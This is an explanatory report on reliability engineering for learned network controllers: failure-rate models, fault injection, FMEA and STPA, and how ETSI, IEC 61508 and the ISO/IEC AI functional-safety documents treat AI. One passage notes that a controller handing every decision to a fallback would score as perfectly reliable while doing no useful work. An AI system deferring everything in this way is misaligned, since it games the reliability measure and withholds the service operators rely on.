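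Stress is the hardest of the three to carry over. Engineers know how a power supply's lifetime depends on its temperature, but they have no similar relation for unusual inputs. If a controller fails in 5 of 100 simulated crowds, the engineer knows only that it fails in about 5% of crowds like these. To estimate failures per year, the engineer also needs the operator's records of how often such crowds occur. Four a year would give 0.2 failures a year. Pan and colleagues therefore use accelerated tests to find out how performance degrades, and whether the system detects the problem and recovers.

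For failures that recur in service, they keep the usual event statistics, as in their analysis of self-driving cars. These statistics can also represent dependence between learned modules. In one of their cases, researchers injected errors into a simulated car's object detection and localisation, and modelled the error rate of each module m as

λₘ(t) = λₘ⁰(t) + Σ λₘₙ(t), summed over all other modules n.

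The first term is the module's own error rate, and the sum is the extra rate triggered by earlier errors in other modules. Suppose detection makes 10 errors an hour, each triggering an average of 0.5 errors in localisation, and localisation makes 2 errors an hour by itself. Localisation then has 2 + 10 × 0.5 = 7 errors an hour. An engineer who treated the modules as independent would try to repair localisation, although five of its seven errors start in detection. In the study, models that ignored the dependence fitted the data less well. However, the researchers knew where the errors began because they had injected them, and engineers running a live network don't have that information.

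Pan and colleagues count it as reliable behaviour when a system recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and refers the case to a person. By that rule, a network controller that passed every decision to its fallback would count as perfectly reliable while saving no energy, so the operator would have to count such handovers separately.

The programme's main weakness is a shortage of data, which Pan and colleagues acknowledge. Most recent studies of AI agents use simulated tasks or invented faults. Collections of real incidents help engineers find similar cases, but they don't record how much the systems were used, so engineers can't calculate failure rates from them. For now, Pan and colleagues describe their recommended controls for agents as "sound engineering practices rather than controls with quantified effects on field reliability".

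### How it compares with two other proposals

Mishra and colleagues tried in 2024 to apply failure rates, MTBF and the bathtub curve to AI. They divide an AI system into data, models, computing infrastructure, software and people. The classical methods fit the infrastructure best. Their case study uses status data from services such as OpenAI's, and a status page typically records when a service was down or slow, not whether its answers were right.

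Extending MTBF to the model itself is harder. Mishra and colleagues connect MTBF with standard accuracy measures such as precision and recall. But those measures count errors per decision, so converting them into hours requires the number of decisions per hour. Pan and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring a measure of exposure.

Mishra and colleagues also cite a model with two streams of failures, one that shrinks as developers make improvements and one that stays constant. This suits a learned controller, which may keep making some mistakes however often engineers retrain it. Suppose the constant stream causes 0.001 failures per hour and the other starts at 0.01 and halves with each release. The total falls from 0.011 to 0.0013 after five releases, but only to 0.00101 after ten. An engineer who assumed that the total would halve with each release would expect about 0.00001 after ten,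 roughly a hundredth of the true rate.

The industrial-automation review is less favourable to the classical methods. In the published version, which covers 95 papers up to October 2025, Morozov and colleagues conclude that engineers need to extend these methods with dynamic risk assessment, digital twins and fault injection, among other things. An earlier manuscript, covering 92 papers, rates 15 groups of methods against 13 features of modern production systems. For AI components, it gives fault trees, block diagrams, Markov models, FMEA and STPA the lowest rating, "not advantageous". It gives fault injection the highest, because engineers can use it on a neural network without first modelling the network formally.

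That seems to contradict Pan and colleagues, who build their programme around FMEA. But the ratings deserve some caution, because they rest partly on the reviewers' background knowledge and the manuscript lists only five papers that address the difficulties of AI components. The reviewers also assessed FMEA in its standard form, and still consider it useful for a preliminary analysis. Pan and colleagues add failure modes for data, memory and interactions, and combine the analysis with testing. An operator could use FMEA to list suspected weaknesses and fault injection to find out which ones are real. Fault injection can't replace the rest of the analysis, because it reveals only some failure scenarios.

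The review found no single method that covers everything, but it describes combinations that fill particular gaps. One study found dangerous scenarios with STPA and then calculated their probabilities with Petri nets. Another used STPA to choose which faults to inject. An older combination, hybrid causal logic, puts the sequence of events at the top, fault trees below it, and a network of conditional probabilities for common causes at the bottom. Fault trees therefore remain useful inside a larger model, as long as another part of the model represents the feedback.

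### Rules for virtualised networks

The European standards body ETSI has a series of documents on the reliability of virtualised networks, and Di Mauro and colleagues describe eight of them. The series includes the availability formula and block diagrams for functions in sequence, and it uses the number of nines as a benchmark. It also covers how to keep a service running during software upgrades and mentions fault injection as a way to test resilience.

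ETSI's definitions are broader than its calculations. A service counts as available only if it can get the resources it needs and the operator admits it, so a cell that a controller wrongly switches off is arguably unavailable even though its equipment works. ETSI also says that bad policies and unusual but legitimate traffic can activate faults. However, Di Mauro and colleagues find no comprehensive formal specifications in the series and no endorsement of particular modelling tools. Nothing in their account of the eight documents is specific to learned controllers, so an operator could satisfy the availability formula with server data alone.

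### Rules for safety functions

IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for functional safety, which concerns electronic systems that protect people, property or the environment from harm. It would apply to a controller whose mistakes could stop a machine's emergency shutdown from working, but normally not to an energy-saving controller that interrupts a video.

The standard defines four levels of safety integrity. For a function in continuous use, the limit on dangerous failures ranges from 0.00001 per hour at the lowest level to 0.00000001 at the highest. Engineers use the rates of random breakdowns to calculate whether the hardware meets the limit. For software, the standard instead prescribes methods of development and verification, because software failures are systematic, meaning that they have a definite cause that only a change to the design or process can remove. Testing alone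 could hardly replace these methods, because a system would need to run for about 300 million hours, or 34,000 years, without a failure to support the strictest limit with 95% confidence.

A frozen controller's wrong decisions are systematic in this sense, but the prescribed methods assume that engineers start from a specification, whereas a learned controller gets its behaviour from data. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), states that mature functional safety standards don't deal with AI and that some forbid it. The technical report describes three ways to use AI: inside a safety function, as the controller of equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for designing safety functions. The second resembles Simplex and lets engineers apply the existing standard to the protective function without certifying the neural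 network.

ISO/IEC classify AI inside the safety function by the kind of technology and its influence on the system. If the relation between a model's inputs and outputs has a well-understood scientific basis, engineers may be able to show that the model meets existing requirements. This is much harder for a model of something nobody fully understands, such as how a crowd will use its phones.

ISO/IEC warn that continuous learning in service undermines verification, because the system's behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. They add that a model that keeps learning from common cases may start to miss rare but critical ones, such as a concert after a quiet season.

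TR 5469 contains guidance, not requirements, as the certification company Nemko points out, but India has adopted it unchanged as a national standard, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024). A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements. *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body DIN, describes the successor's first part as requirements for the same three uses of AI, to be applied together with existing functional safety standards. The British standards body BSI says these requirements cover all types of AI, with specific details on machine learning. The third part, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project record for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part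 3*.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, including those caused by performance limitations. ISO/IEC name it as one of the standards that already have content on AI. It suits a learned controller better than IEC 61508 does because it addresses hazards such as a wrong prediction by a program with no fault. ISO/PAS 8800 is about AI in road vehicles. ISO (2026) registered proposals in February for two new parts, one on definitions and concepts and one on general requirements.

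The table compares the documents. "Open" means that the published scope or project notice doesn't settle the point.

| Document | Accepts a learned controller? | Allows learning in service? | Asks for a failure probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETSI reliability series | No specific rule | No specific rule; covers software upgrades | Gives availability formulas and benchmarks |
| IEC 61508 | Makes no provision for one inside a safety function | Makes no provision for it | Yes for random hardware failures; prescribes methods for software |
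| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Yes, as guidance | Warns that it undermines verification | No, since it sets no requirements |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | Yes | Open | Open |
| ISO 21448 | Yes | Open | Asks for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Yes, in road vehicles | Open | Open |

These documents do not show whether 3GPP, which specifies mobile networks, or the O-RAN Alliance, which specifies Open RAN, prescribes a reliability method for learned controllers. An operator would have to check both bodies' specifications. Complying with the vehicle standards would not be a substitute, because they were written for a different kind of harm.

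### Matching methods to parts

An operator can start by dividing the loop into parts and choosing a method for each one:

| Part of the loop | Suitable method | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, links, power and virtual machines | Block diagram or fault tree | Failure and repair records, including shared causes |
| Spares and repair crews | Markov chain | Rates of failure, detection and repair |
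| Fallback controller | Standby formulas and regular tests | Breakdown rate, test interval and results of real switchovers |
| Data or models that several functions share | Common-cause analysis | Counts of joint failures from controllers running side by side |
| Frozen learned controller | Failure statistics for each version | Decisions or hours under live conditions, with a clear definition of failure |
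| Controller that learns in service | Drift regimes, with limits on its actions | Failure rate in each regime, and times to detect drift and recover |
| Feedback through the network | Stability analysis or a dynamic method | Measured delays and responses, and a simulator checked against the live network |
| Several controllers together | STPA, then joint tests and fault injection | A map of who controls what, and joint runs under realistic traffic |
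| Safety monitor | Catch rate and false-alarm rate | Unsafe proposals identified independently of the monitor |
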